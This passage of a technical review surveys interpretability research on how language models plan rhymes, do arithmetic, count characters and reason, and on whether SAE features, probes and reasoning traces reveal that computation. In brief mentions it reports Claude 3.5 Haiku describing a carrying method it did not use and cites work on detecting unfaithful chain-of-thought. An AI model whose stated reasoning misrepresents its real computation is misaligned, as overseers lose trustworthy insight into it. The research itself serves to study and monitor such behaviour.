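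Plans for a specific word are harder to infer from the text. After "grab it", a reader can tell that a rhyme is due and could list "rabbit" and "habit" as candidates, but can't be sure which one the model has chosen. A labeller would probably also miss the planning cases, because a corpus must contain many more occurrences of "rabbit" than line breaks before lines that end with it. Rhyme planning therefore gives the second premise some support, but mostly for the choice among several reasonable continuations, since it is often clear from the text that a plan is needed.

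### Rhyme planning in open models

If planning of this sort is rare, it matters less for labels than the Claude examples suggest. By Hanna and Ameisen's demanding standard, a model plans only if its representation of a future word causes it both to write that word later (forward planning) and to write text that prepares for the word (backward planning). Choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming meets both conditions. Hanna and Ameisen studied the features of Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and only the largest chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. Suppressing the planning features reduced correct uses of "an", and strengthening them fivefold corrected many of the smaller models' mistakes.

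The same models planned little when they wrote couplets. At the end of the first line, the researchers suppressed the features for its rhyme sound and strengthened those for a different sound. The larger models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary rhyming. But the words before the rhyme fitted the new ending no better than the original words did. The graphs suggest a simpler method, in which features for "near the end of a line" become active late in the second line and cause the model to retrieve the earlier sound it has to match. Those features track the model's progress through its own text, which a reader can easily recognise.

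Even when a probe can read a plan from a model's activations, the model may not use that plan. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyme from activations at the line break. In the largest models from three families, these probes did much better than probes at the first word of the next line. They then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a poem that had a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B regularly switched to the new rhyme. The replacement had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because these models kept using information from the last word of the first line.

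In Gemma-3-27B, the information moved from the rhyme word to the line break at around layer 30. Five attention heads, which are separate units within the attention layers, carried most of it.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tried the Claude experiment on four open models with at most 2.6 billion weights. Steering changed the rhyme only when applied next to where the model writes it. When Jacopin steered at the line break and let the model compose the whole line, the injected word usually became the first word of the line, and the rhyme stayed the same. Jacopin chose the features by the words they promote, so this test could have missed a plan held in other features. Replacing the entire activation at the line break, at every layer, covers those features too, and it also had almost no effect.

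| Model | Change made before the second line | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Inject a feature for a word at the line break | 70% of 25 poems ended with the word |
| Gemma-3-27B | Replace the activation at the line break | 63% of samples took the new rhyme at the best layer |
| Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B | Same | Close to zero |
| Qwen-3 14B | Steer rhyme features at the end of the first line | About 40% took the new rhyme |
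| Small open models | Replace the line-break activation at every layer | 11 of 1,260 lines took the new rhyme, against 4 without the change |

The percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the models. The Gemma-3-27B figure also comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a confidence interval of 48% to 78%. Still, size alone doesn't explain which models plan at the line break, since Llama-3.1-70B is larger than Gemma-3-27B.

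These findings don't establish the extent to which reasoning models plan. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage planning, because the training text supplies the correct next word even after a bad prediction. Reinforcement learning may reward planning more, because a model trained on its own output has to continue from its earlier choices. Their experiments did not test this idea.

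### Adding without carrying

For arithmetic, the hard part is often finding the input label. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "calc: 36+59=". One path estimated the sum at roughly 92, while another computed its last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which doesn't match either path.

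An important feature in the second path is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The researchers identified such features by running the model on a grid of 10,000 prompts, which covered every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, and plotting how strongly each feature was active at the equals sign. This method is still input-grounded, but the researchers designed the inputs instead of taking them from a corpus.

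In ordinary text, the same feature was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the model could predict the publication year by adding 36 to 1959, which gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

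An explainer given that citation might well write "publication years" without looking for an addition. But the label "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" is short, and a reader who knows the journal's founding date can apply it. It leaves out what the sum is for. In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", features for "4 + 5" promote the answer "9" and also feed the computation that multiplies 9 by 3. Other features that respond to the type of expression help determine which of these happens.

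In longer calculations, several unwritten intermediate results can appear in order. *Verbalizable Representations* applied the J-lens to Claude Opus 4.5 at the end of "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". First, 21 reached the top of the readout at about 71% of the model's depth. Then 42 followed about eight percentage points deeper, and the answer, 49, reached the top only in the final layers. Replacing activations at different depths confirmed the order.

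A reader can work out from the text that 21 and 42 are needed, but not why the model represents them at different depths, since all three values appear at the same token. A label for a feature in one layer could reflect this difference only if the labeller had enough sums to compare.

Swapping number words also works less well than swapping countries. In a test with sixteen kinds of question, such as the capital of a country or its language, swaps gave the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps of number words did poorly, and those words were only weakly present in the lens before the swap. The model may compute small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't line up with the words.

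A plausible label for a numerical feature can also be wrong about its effect. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* examined how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the missing digits should be greater than 11. In its top examples, the feature with the most influence on the answer "18" was active on larger years in passages full of dates, which suggested that it compares years. But when the researchers varied the starting year, the feature promoted roughly the same large numbers each time, including 62 even when the war had started in 1790. They note that this test measures one feature in isolation, so the comparison may depend on several features working together.

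### Counting characters without a number word

Some unwritten intermediates have a clear input label but no readable word. Many documents, such as old emails and court rulings, break lines at a fixed width. To predict a line break, a model has to count the characters on the current line, infer the limit from earlier lines and check whether the next word will fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

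In one prompt with a limit of 50 characters, the last line reached "also called" and the next word, "aluminum", was too long to fit. The graph contained features for the position in the line and for the width of the previous line. These features activated others for the remaining space, which combined with features for the planned word to predict a line break. With a different question about a chemical element, the next word, "tin", fitted, and the model wrote it.

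Of the features on "called", one was active at character counts of about 35 to 55 and another at about 45 to 65. To find more, the researchers averaged every feature's activation at each character count and found ten with smooth peaks. Together, these ten features approximate a curve that lies mostly within six dimensions of the residual stream. Removing those dimensions hurt predictions much more when the next token was a line break than when it wasn't. Substituting the average activation for a different character count changed where the model broke the line.

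"Between 35 and 55 characters since the last line break" is a complete input label that anyone who can count can apply. It would be hard to find by reading snippets, because the tokens on which the feature is active share no subject or spelling. The researchers found this family of features because they already suspected what to count. The label again omits how the model uses the count, but the reader can recognise the state it describes.

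The J-lens gives nothing comparable. When *Verbalizable Representations* had a model continue text of this kind, no number words appeared in the readout, and swapping all counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the paper instead asked the model for the length of a line, number words appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Across eleven passages, the swap shifted answers to explicit questions but not the line breaks. This fits the paper's broader finding that suppressing the J-space spares many routine skills but harms multi-step reasoning.

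A method that reads words can therefore miss an unwritten count, even when the inputs that activate the count's feature give it a good label. A planned rhyme is easier to identify from the words its feature promotes than from the passages that activate it. Neither method identifies all the unwritten steps and plans in a forward pass.

### One token at a time

The successful examples are a selected group. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When an error term has a large influence, the trace stops there because error terms have no inputs or labels. The replacement model may also reach the same output by a different route from the original, so interventions are needed to check the traced route.

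Fixing the attention patterns hides further steps. The graph shows what information moves from one position to another, but not why. In a prompt asking for the opposite of "small", antonym features seem to help produce "large" by changing what some heads attend to, and the graph omits that connection. This omission could be serious in a reasoning trace, where much of the reasoning may consist of choosing which earlier step to return to.

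Long reasoning chains are also a practical obstacle, because each graph explains one output token and a small reasoning model can write about 13,000 tokens on a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. With 300 nodes per graph after pruning, tracing every token would leave almost four million nodes to examine, although many features would recur. Researchers have therefore traced only selected tokens. *GraphGhost* (2025) works backwards from an answer, tracing the earlier tokens that contributed to it. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens and combines the results into one graph per sentence, to look for written reasoning that doesn't match the computation.

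The shape of a graph can also carry information about reasoning errors, even if nobody has labelled its features. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) built a graph for each step that Llama 3.1 8B wrote. They then trained a classifier to spot wrong steps from properties such as the number of nodes, the density of connections and the spread of influence. Its AUROC, the probability of ranking a random wrong step above a random correct one, was 0.92 on synthetic arithmetic, compared with 0.76 for the best alternative, and 0.70 on school maths problems, compared with 0.63. The team avoided reasoning models because their searching and backtracking would obscure the computation behind a single step.

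Hu, Ward and colleagues traced a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026). They trained transcoders only on the difference between its MLP layers and those of the model it was built from. After about 1,100 tokens on a competition problem, the reasoning model correctly concluded that the answer was 70, and its most likely next token was "Wait".

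The strongest contributions in the graph came from features that promote words such as "Wait". These drew on the original model's representations and on features active on the prompt's formatting. The graph had no meaningful edge from the "70", and none of the new features in it seemed to check the result or express uncertainty, so it gives no clear evidence that the model doubted its answer. Removing the word-promoting and formatting features, about 2.5% of the total, cut the rate of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and roughly halved the length of the responses. Accuracy held steady on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth.

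"Promotes 'Wait'" is an output-grounded label, and it describes these features well. But the model's hesitation may still have come from a check that the graph missed, because the transcoders covered only what training had changed in the MLP layers, not the original MLP layers or attention. The input label "incorrect results" would be wrong here, since 70 was the right answer.

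## Features found in reasoning traces: reasoning or its vocabulary

One way to make input labels work for features that track reasoning is to take the passages from reasoning traces. Standard labelling runs use web text, in which few people write "Wait, let me check that" after a calculation. In a trace, such a feature should be active right next to the reasoning it tracks, so an explainer could describe it in the usual way. Several groups have tried this since 2025 and reported features for doubt, reflection and backtracking. But traces differ from other text in both wording and reasoning, and a feature that is active on them could be responding to either.

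### Choosing candidates by contrast

An SAE has thousands of features, and most have nothing to do with reasoning. To find candidates, researchers usually run the model on reasoning text and on other text, and keep the features that are much more active on the reasoning text. This is called contrastive selection. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, use a typical version. (Their study also circulated as *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*.) They take each feature's highest activation in each snippet, average it over the reasoning snippets ($\bar{a}_i^{R}$) and over the others ($\bar{a}_i^{N}$), and divide the difference by the pooled standard deviation $s_i$:

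$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{R}-\bar{a}_i^{N}}{s_i}$$

This is Cohen's $d$, a common measure of effect size. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A feature that averages 5 on reasoning text and 3 on other text, with a standard deviation of 2, has a $d$ of 1.

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, start from words instead. They compared traces by DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model, with reference solutions to the same problems, and looked for words that were much more frequent in the traces. They dropped words that are common in books and chose ten that seemed to mark reasoning. Their measure, ReasonScore, compares a feature's activity near these words with its activity elsewhere:

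$$\mathrm{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i(D_R)}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_R)}\,H_i^{\alpha} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i(D_N)}{\sum_j \mu_j(D_N)}$$

$D_R$ contains the tokens from two before each reasoning word to three after it, and $D_N$ contains all other tokens. $\mu_i$ is the feature's average strength, so each fraction is the feature's share of all feature activity in that set. $H_i$ is the entropy of the feature's activity across the ten words, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.7.

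The entropy term penalises features that respond to only a few of the words. A feature active only near "wait" would have $H_i = 0$, so its score couldn't be positive. One equally active near two of the ten words would have $H_i = \ln 2/\ln 10 \approx 0.30$, which multiplies its first term by about 0.43. ReasonScore therefore excludes features that detect a single word, but a feature for hesitant phrasing in general can score well whether or not the model is hesitating.

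### Steering with the chosen features

Galichin and colleagues applied ReasonScore to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's reasoning traces. They kept the 200 highest-scoring of their SAE's 65,536 features. After reading the examples that activated each feature most strongly and the words it promoted, they judged that 46 expressed uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Many of the other 154 had activation patterns too ambiguous to classify.

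Next, they strengthened features while the model solved problems. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of these features, with the average reasoning length in thousands of tokens in brackets. MATH-500 has 500 maths problems, and GPQA Diamond has hard science questions.

| Strengthened feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 (12.4) | 93.2 (3.9) | 50.0 (7.9) |
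| 61104, uncertainty | 66.7 (12.0) | 95.0 (3.6) | 53.0 (7.5) |
| 4395, reflection | 56.7 (14.7) | 95.4 (4.1) | 52.0 (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7 (14.1) | 94.0 (4.7) | 51.0 (9.0) |
| 3942 | 56.7 (11.1) | 93.0 (3.4) | 46.5 (6.7) |

The accuracy gains are less reliable than they look. The researchers first tried all 46 features on MATH-500 and kept the nine that did best, plus feature 3942 because it shortened the responses. Some of the improvement on MATH-500 is therefore due to selection. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the largest gain amounts to four more correct answers and most of the others to one. The effect on length is clearer. Feature 16778 made the reasoning 14% to 21% longer on all three benchmarks, while feature 61104, which had the largest gain on AIME, made it slightly shorter.

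These features change how the model reasons, but a feature that only makes "wait" or "alternatively" more likely could do that too, because the model continues from what it has just written.

### Whether reasoning training creates the features

Galichin and colleagues also asked whether the 46 features exist before a model learns to reason. They trained an SAE on the original Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary text, then continued training it after switching to the reasoning model, to reasoning text, or to both in turn. They counted a feature as present if the new dictionary had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

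| Model | Text used to train the SAE | Share of the 46 features present |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 0% |
| Reasoning | Ordinary | 0% |
| Original | Reasoning | 4% |
| Reasoning | Reasoning | 51% or 60%, depending on the order of the switches |

They conclude that the features emerge only after reasoning training. The second row calls for caution, because the reasoning model also appears to have none of these features when the SAE is trained only on ordinary text. An SAE gains little from storing a feature that its training text rarely activates, so the features it finds depend on that text as well as on the model.

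The comparison between the last two rows is better evidence because the text is the same, so something about the model did change. Training may have rotated existing directions rather than created new ones, and Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold could miss a rotated feature. The final stage also uses the same model as the SAE that supplied the 46 features, and similar text, so features of any kind should match better there. Running the same comparison on features unrelated to reasoning would show how much of the rise comes from this general improvement in matching.

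*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that reasoning training mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. The graph that Hu and colleagues traced for "Wait" fits this view, because the features promoting the word drew on representations from the original model.

### Where a trace begins

The interpretability company Goodfire trained two SAEs on the full 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1, one using a mixed set of reasoning problems and the other using mathematics. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) describes features for behaviours such as backtracking. It also reports that the active features change markedly between the prompt, the reasoning trace and the final answer. A corpus drawn from only one of these parts would therefore give an incomplete picture of many features.

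Goodfire suggests that R1 in effect treats the opening of its reasoning trace as part of the prompt, because that opening was so common in training. Steering R1 from the first token of its trace failed. It worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,". Goodfire also found tokens with unusually strong activations near the end of this opening, whereas other models normally have them at the very start of a response. A labeller who took the first lines of each trace as examples of reasoning might be sampling something closer to a stock opening.

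Goodfire also reports that strengthening some features too far made R1 return to its original behaviour before its output became incoherent. Goodfire hypothesises that the model detects the disturbance in its activations and corrects for it. If so, the model would have a state about its own reasoning, but Goodfire had not yet systematically studied when or why the model reverts.

### Higher scores, but still close to zero

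*How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, by Chen, Plaat and van Stein, tests whether reasoning text makes features easier to label, which should raise the labels' scores. The researchers gave two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, school maths problems, either alone or after three worked examples with step-by-step solutions. They trained a separate SAE for each condition, had GPT-3.5 label the features from their top-activating examples, and scored the labels by simulation.

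| Model | Average score with worked examples | Average score without |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.056 | −0.013 |

The difference for the larger model is statistically significant, with 50 features in each condition, but a score of 0.056 means that the average label hardly predicted its feature. The activations came from layer 2 at the last token of the input, before the model had written anything. The three worked examples were the same for every problem, which may have made the activations more uniform and easier to predict. The result is evidence about how a small model processes a prompt that contains reasoning, but it is little evidence about a reasoning model's own traces.

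Chen and colleagues also copied feature values from the run with worked examples into the run without them, which made the correct answer more likely in Pythia-2.8B. Copying randomly chosen features often worked better than copying those picked by contrastive selection, which ranks features by how much they differ between the runs. The useful information therefore seems to be spread over many features, and contrastive selection could miss a large part of it.

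### Adding a few words to ordinary text

Ma and colleagues tested whether candidate features found by contrasting reasoning with other text respond to reasoning or to its wording. They required a genuine reasoning feature to be much more active on reasoning than on other text, stay inactive on ordinary text that contains phrases typical of reasoning, and stay active on paraphrases of the reasoning.

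Their main experiments cover two Gemma 3 models, at three layers each, and the reasoning model that Galichin and colleagues studied, with the same SAE. They took 64-token snippets of reasoning text from two collections, one of hard maths problems and one of general questions, and snippets of the same length from a large web corpus of ordinary text. For each of the 14 combinations of model, layer and collection, they kept the 100 features with the highest Cohen's $d$.

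The first test was token injection. For each feature, the researchers found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most strongly in the reasoning text and inserted a few of them into ordinary snippets. A typical insertion was three tokens, less than 5% of the snippet. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens, such as putting them at the start or scattering them through the text, and classified each feature by the largest resulting effect. The table shows the percentage of candidate features in each class for some of the combinations, including one from a supplementary test on Gemma 2.

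| Model, layer and reasoning text | Large effect | Medium | Small | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 22, maths | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22, maths | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Reasoning model, layer 19, maths | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Reasoning model, layer 19, general | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13, general | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

Across the 14 main combinations, 45% to 90% of candidates responded to the added words, but only 23% to 66% showed a large effect. In the Gemma 2 models, 43% to 56% responded, and at most 8% showed a large effect. The wording therefore explains many of the candidates well, but the share varies by model.

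The activation strengths give similarly mixed results. For the Gemma-3-12B features in the table, the median activation was 26 on ordinary text, 69 after the insertions and 144 on reasoning text, so the added words closed less than half of the gap. The averages were 417, 550 and 558, which makes the gap look almost closed, but a few features with very large activations can dominate an average.

### Counterexamples and paraphrases

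Features that barely responded to added words might still have responded to reasoning, so Ma and colleagues tested a sample of them further. They gave the language model Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top examples and asked it to guess what the feature detects. The model then wrote ordinary text that fit the guess, and paraphrases of the top examples that were meant to keep the reasoning but change the wording.

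A counterexample had to activate the feature at more than half of the feature's maximum activation on the original reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted against the feature if it reduced the activation to below 5% of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds and could stop once it had found three such counterexamples and three such paraphrases.

None of the 248 features tested in the main experiments passed, nor did any of the 117 tested in Llama-3.1-8B and two Gemma 2 models. Gemini made the final classification, with high confidence for 236 of the 248. The reasoning model had the least certain results, with high confidence for only 14 of its 20 features on the maths text.

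One feature of Gemma-3-4B was active on a reasoning trace about sharing 17 candies between two children. It was also strongly active on "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated." When Gemini removed "I need to" and "I should" from the candy trace but kept the division and the remainder, the feature was no longer active. Gemini's final description of the feature was first-person narration of the next steps, whatever the subject.

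In the Gemma 3 models, the 100 features selected using the maths collection and the 100 selected using the general questions had only 11 to 32 in common. This also fits the same account, because the two lists should have shared many features if the candidates tracked reasoning in general.

### Why an SAE might prefer the cue

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might store the vocabulary of reasoning more readily than the reasoning itself. Suppose an activation is

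$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is a fixed direction for a cue such as "wait", and $g$ is a random vector of average squared length 1, spread evenly over $m$ other directions. The spread stands for the many ways of expressing the same reasoning. Even if the dictionary contains all of these directions, the penalty on activity shrinks every coordinate $x_i$ of $h$ towards zero:

$$z_i = \mathrm{sign}(x_i)\,\max\!\big(|x_i| - \lambda/2,\; 0\big)$$

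Take $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $m = 900$. The cue's coordinate of 1 shrinks only to 0.9. The varied part's coordinates are typically about $1/\sqrt{900} \approx 0.03$ in size, well below the cut-off of 0.1, so nearly all of them become zero. At most 0.3% of the varied part's squared length survives on average, by the bound that Ma and colleagues prove.

The argument holds only if reasoning has no steady direction of its own. If all instances of doubt shared one direction, an SAE could keep it as easily as it keeps the direction for "wait". Ma and colleagues use the model to motivate their experiments, not to describe how SAEs train.

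### How strict the tests are

Some of the counterexamples are debatable. Working out which tyre looks low is simple reasoning, and many of the other texts Gemini wrote are plans for household tasks. A feature for planning the next step should arguably be active on those plans.

Some of the paraphrases also remove the deliberation itself. In one original, the writer considers which areas of AI research have attracted the most attention, while the paraphrase only states that generative AI is advancing quickly. A feature that tracks deliberation should be inactive on that paraphrase. The candy example is harder to dismiss this way, because its paraphrase still works through the division.

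The study also has no comparison group of features for ordinary subjects. A feature for baking might also fail if a language model had ten rounds to find three recipes that didn't activate the feature. The neurons that Huang and colleagues checked stayed inactive on many texts that fit their labels, even without a search for the hardest cases. The failures show that no tested feature responds to reasoning and nothing else, which is a demanding standard.

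The tests also did not cover the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues had checked by hand. Ma and colleagues used the same SAE but chose their candidates by Cohen's $d$ instead of ReasonScore. ReasonScore starts from a list of words, so there is no obvious reason to expect its features to do better.

The two studies also report different effects from steering. Ma and colleagues strengthened three candidate features in Gemma-3-12B and describe the results as minimal changes or losses. Some losses were large. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 37.9% to 13.6% for one feature and to 20.2% for another. These results don't refute the gains that Galichin and colleagues report, because the models and features differ, but they show that a feature can strongly affect performance without qualifying as a reasoning feature.

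### Formatting in a reward model

*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the ReasonScore paper, examined a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Using it to choose the best of five candidate steps improved ordinary maths models considerably, but reasoning models did not improve and some got worse.

To find out why, they trained SAEs on the reward model and compared its activations on text from the two kinds of model. They selected the 50 features that were at least about 2.3 times as active on the reasoning models' text and stayed more active on it across different models and datasets. Ten of these responded to mathematical content or the structure of a solution, and the other 40 responded to spacing, punctuation, special characters and similar details.

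This 80% describes how one model reads other models' traces, so it can't be applied to features inside a model that is reasoning. The comparison was also between two sets of maths solutions, which naturally brings out differences in style. Still, the result shows that a contrast meant to find reasoning features can easily select something else. Dontsov and colleagues think the formatting features explain the reward model's poor judgement of reasoning traces. That is plausible, but their evidence is correlational. Removing the features to see whether the scores improve would be a stronger test.

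### Accurate labels for something other than reasoning

These results weaken claims about reasoning features, but not the case for input labels. The label "first-person narration of the next steps" is short, and a reader can apply it without the model. When Ma and colleagues reject a feature, they usually replace a wrong input label with a better one that they found by writing new inputs. In the terms used for the feature on 398, a usable description existed and the original labeller missed it.

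So these features do not support the second premise of the case for breakdown, that many states about reasoning cannot be recognised in the text. Other features would be more likely to support it. Contrastive selection finds states whose activity differs between two kinds of text, and ReasonScore finds states that are active near certain words. Both methods could easily miss an unwritten 408 or a doubt that the model never expresses. The 64-token snippets would also exclude any feature that depends on how a long argument is going.

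Ma and colleagues stress that words and reasoning are coupled. A reasoning model works by writing, and once it has written "Wait" it is more likely to go back and check. A feature that promotes "Wait" can therefore be part of how the model reasons even if it carries no information about whether the last step was right. They also acknowledge that some features may respond to both a cue and the reasoning, or that the reasoning may be spread over many features, none of which would pass the test on its own.

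### Larger units than a token

Another reply is that a single token is the wrong unit. The same word can play different roles in different steps, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, argue that reasoning is easier to see at the level of sentences. They split a small reasoning model's traces into steps and trained an SAE only on the activation at the marker that ends each step. GPT-5 then classified the steps as reflection, backtracking or other, and the researchers averaged the features most specific to reflection into one direction, $w$. During new problems, they changed the activation at the end of each step by removing or strengthening its component along $w$:

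$$h' = h - \alpha\, w\,(w^\top h)$$

On AIME 2025, the model normally averaged 90.5 reflection steps per problem. This fell to 58.6 with the strongest suppression and rose to 166.9 with the strongest amplification. The same direction, learned from maths, also changed the amount of reflection on science and logic questions.

They then searched for features that would make the model's predictions more certain. Adding the resulting "confidence" direction cut reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9, but the model got one fewer answer right out of 30. More steps began with calculation, and fewer with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".

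However, these experiments changed the last layer's activation just before the model chooses the first word of the next step. No later layer uses that activation, so the change can affect the trace only through the word the model chooses. A direction that makes "Wait" more or less likely would have the same effect. Taking one activation per step is therefore not enough to separate reasoning from its vocabulary.

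Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, go further and encode the whole step. Their encoder reads the earlier steps and the current one, and compresses the current one into a sparse vector $z$. A decoder then has to rewrite the step from $z$ and the earlier text $C$. If the step consists of tokens $t_1,\dots,t_L$, training minimises

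$$-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log P(t_i \mid C, z, t_{<i}) + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

Because the decoder already has the earlier text $C$, the vector should hold only what the step adds. This was checked by decoding vectors alongside the wrong earlier text. Three language model judges rated the results' independence from the original context at least 4.91 out of 5 on average.

The vectors predicted the length of a school maths step to within about 2 tokens, whereas features from an ordinary SAE were off by 26 to 29. The vectors also predicted whether a step was correct somewhat better than always giving the more common answer. Patterns of words predicted when each feature was active with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 79% in the best setting, so input labels work fairly well on these features.

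This is partly by design. The encoder and decoder start as copies of a small language model, but training turns them into a system for compressing text. Their features describe the finished step, not what the model computed to write it. An unwritten 408 would appear in $z$ only if it helped to reconstruct the written text.

### Averaging over a whole turn

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, stay closer to the model's own activations. They average the residual stream over all the tokens $T$ in one turn of a conversation and train an SAE on the result:

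$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T} x_t$$

Averaging smooths away details that change from token to token and keeps what persists, such as topic, tone or the kind of answer. It also gives a long turn the same number of active features as a short one. Labels still come from top-activating examples, but each example is now a whole turn.

In one conversation, a user asks for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, and the assistant answers 95 instead of 88. The ordinary SAE had features for digits and numerical reasoning, while the turn-averaged SAE had one labeled "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles". An explainer found this label by looking at more text at once, and the feature on 398 needed a label of this kind.

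Der and colleagues summarise a wider comparison in Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates*. A language model judged the features and preferred the turn-averaged ones 77% of the time as a complete description of a turn. The turn-averaged features were worse for picking out the right turn from a set of ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for ordinary features, which often contain specific words. They still gave better descriptions on turns 150 times the average length in training, which is encouraging for long traces. But the experiments used ordinary chat and a non-reasoning model, and averaging over a whole trace could hide the moment when a model notices a mistake.

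None of these three methods has yet passed the tests that Ma and colleagues used. Turn-averaged features would probably resist token injection, since three added words make up only 1% of a 300-token turn. Paraphrase would be a harder test, because a change of style affects the whole turn and averaging would not remove it. The digit puzzle also needs the simpler check of replacing 95 with 88. If the feature stays active, it detects a kind of puzzle that chatbots tend to get wrong, and "incorrect" does not belong in its label.

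## Probes on reasoning models: what activations hold beyond the written text

A probe can test more directly whether a model represents 95 as the wrong answer. Researchers collect right and wrong answers and train a classifier on the model's activations to tell them apart. Since 2025, several groups have applied this method to whole reasoning traces. Their probes predict whether a trace will end in the right answer, or which answer it will reach, well before it gets there. These results would support the second premise of the case for breakdown, that many states about reasoning cannot be recognised in the text, but only if a reader of the same text could not have made the same predictions.

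### Labels that come from outcomes

Most of these probes take the activation $h$ at one token and turn it into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the direction $w$ and the offset $b$ until $p$ is high for examples labelled 1 and low for examples labelled 0. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses a simpler method. It averages the activations on questions that the model later answered "yes", subtracts the average for "no", and scores a new activation by how closely its direction matches that of the difference.

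The labels record whether the model later answered correctly, which answer it gave, or whether it retracted a step. They can also come from an experiment. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) labels a state 1 if copying it into a run without written reasoning makes the model answer correctly. This happened for 17% of states in one model and 28% in another.

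Researchers take outcome labels from how a trace ends, so the labels don't depend on what an explainer notices in a passage. A researcher can label a passage "the model will get this wrong" even if nothing in it looks wrong.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes of this kind on six open reasoning models. They split each trace wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt. Another language model found the intermediate answer in each piece and checked it against the true one. The probe's input was the last layer's activation at the end of the piece. Its AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones was mostly above 0.7, and it exceeded 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, though that test had only 25 problems.

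The probe can also be used to stop reasoning early. Cutting off one model's traces once the probe's confidence in an intermediate answer reached 85% saved about 24% of the tokens, and accuracy fell only slightly, from 88.6% to 88.2%. The model had kept writing after its activations indicated a correct answer.

### What a reader could tell from the same text

An activation in an ordinary transformer is a function of the text, so it can't hold more information about the outcome than the text does. If $Z$ is the outcome, $s$ the text and $h(s)$ the activation, then

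$$I(Z; h(s)) \le I(Z; s)$$

An ideal reader with unlimited computing power could therefore always match the probe. A study of hidden content needs a baseline: a strong reader given the same text and training labels as the probe.

Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, ran such a comparison on two models that write a short chain of thought but are not reasoning models. Their reader was BERT, a small language model from 2018. One of their tests used 1,000 olympiad maths problems, chosen so that Llama-3.1-8B solved exactly half. Before the model had written anything, the three ways of predicting its success had these accuracies:

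| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always guess the same outcome | 50.0% |
| BERT, given the question | 69.1% |
| Probe on the model's activations | 76.4% |

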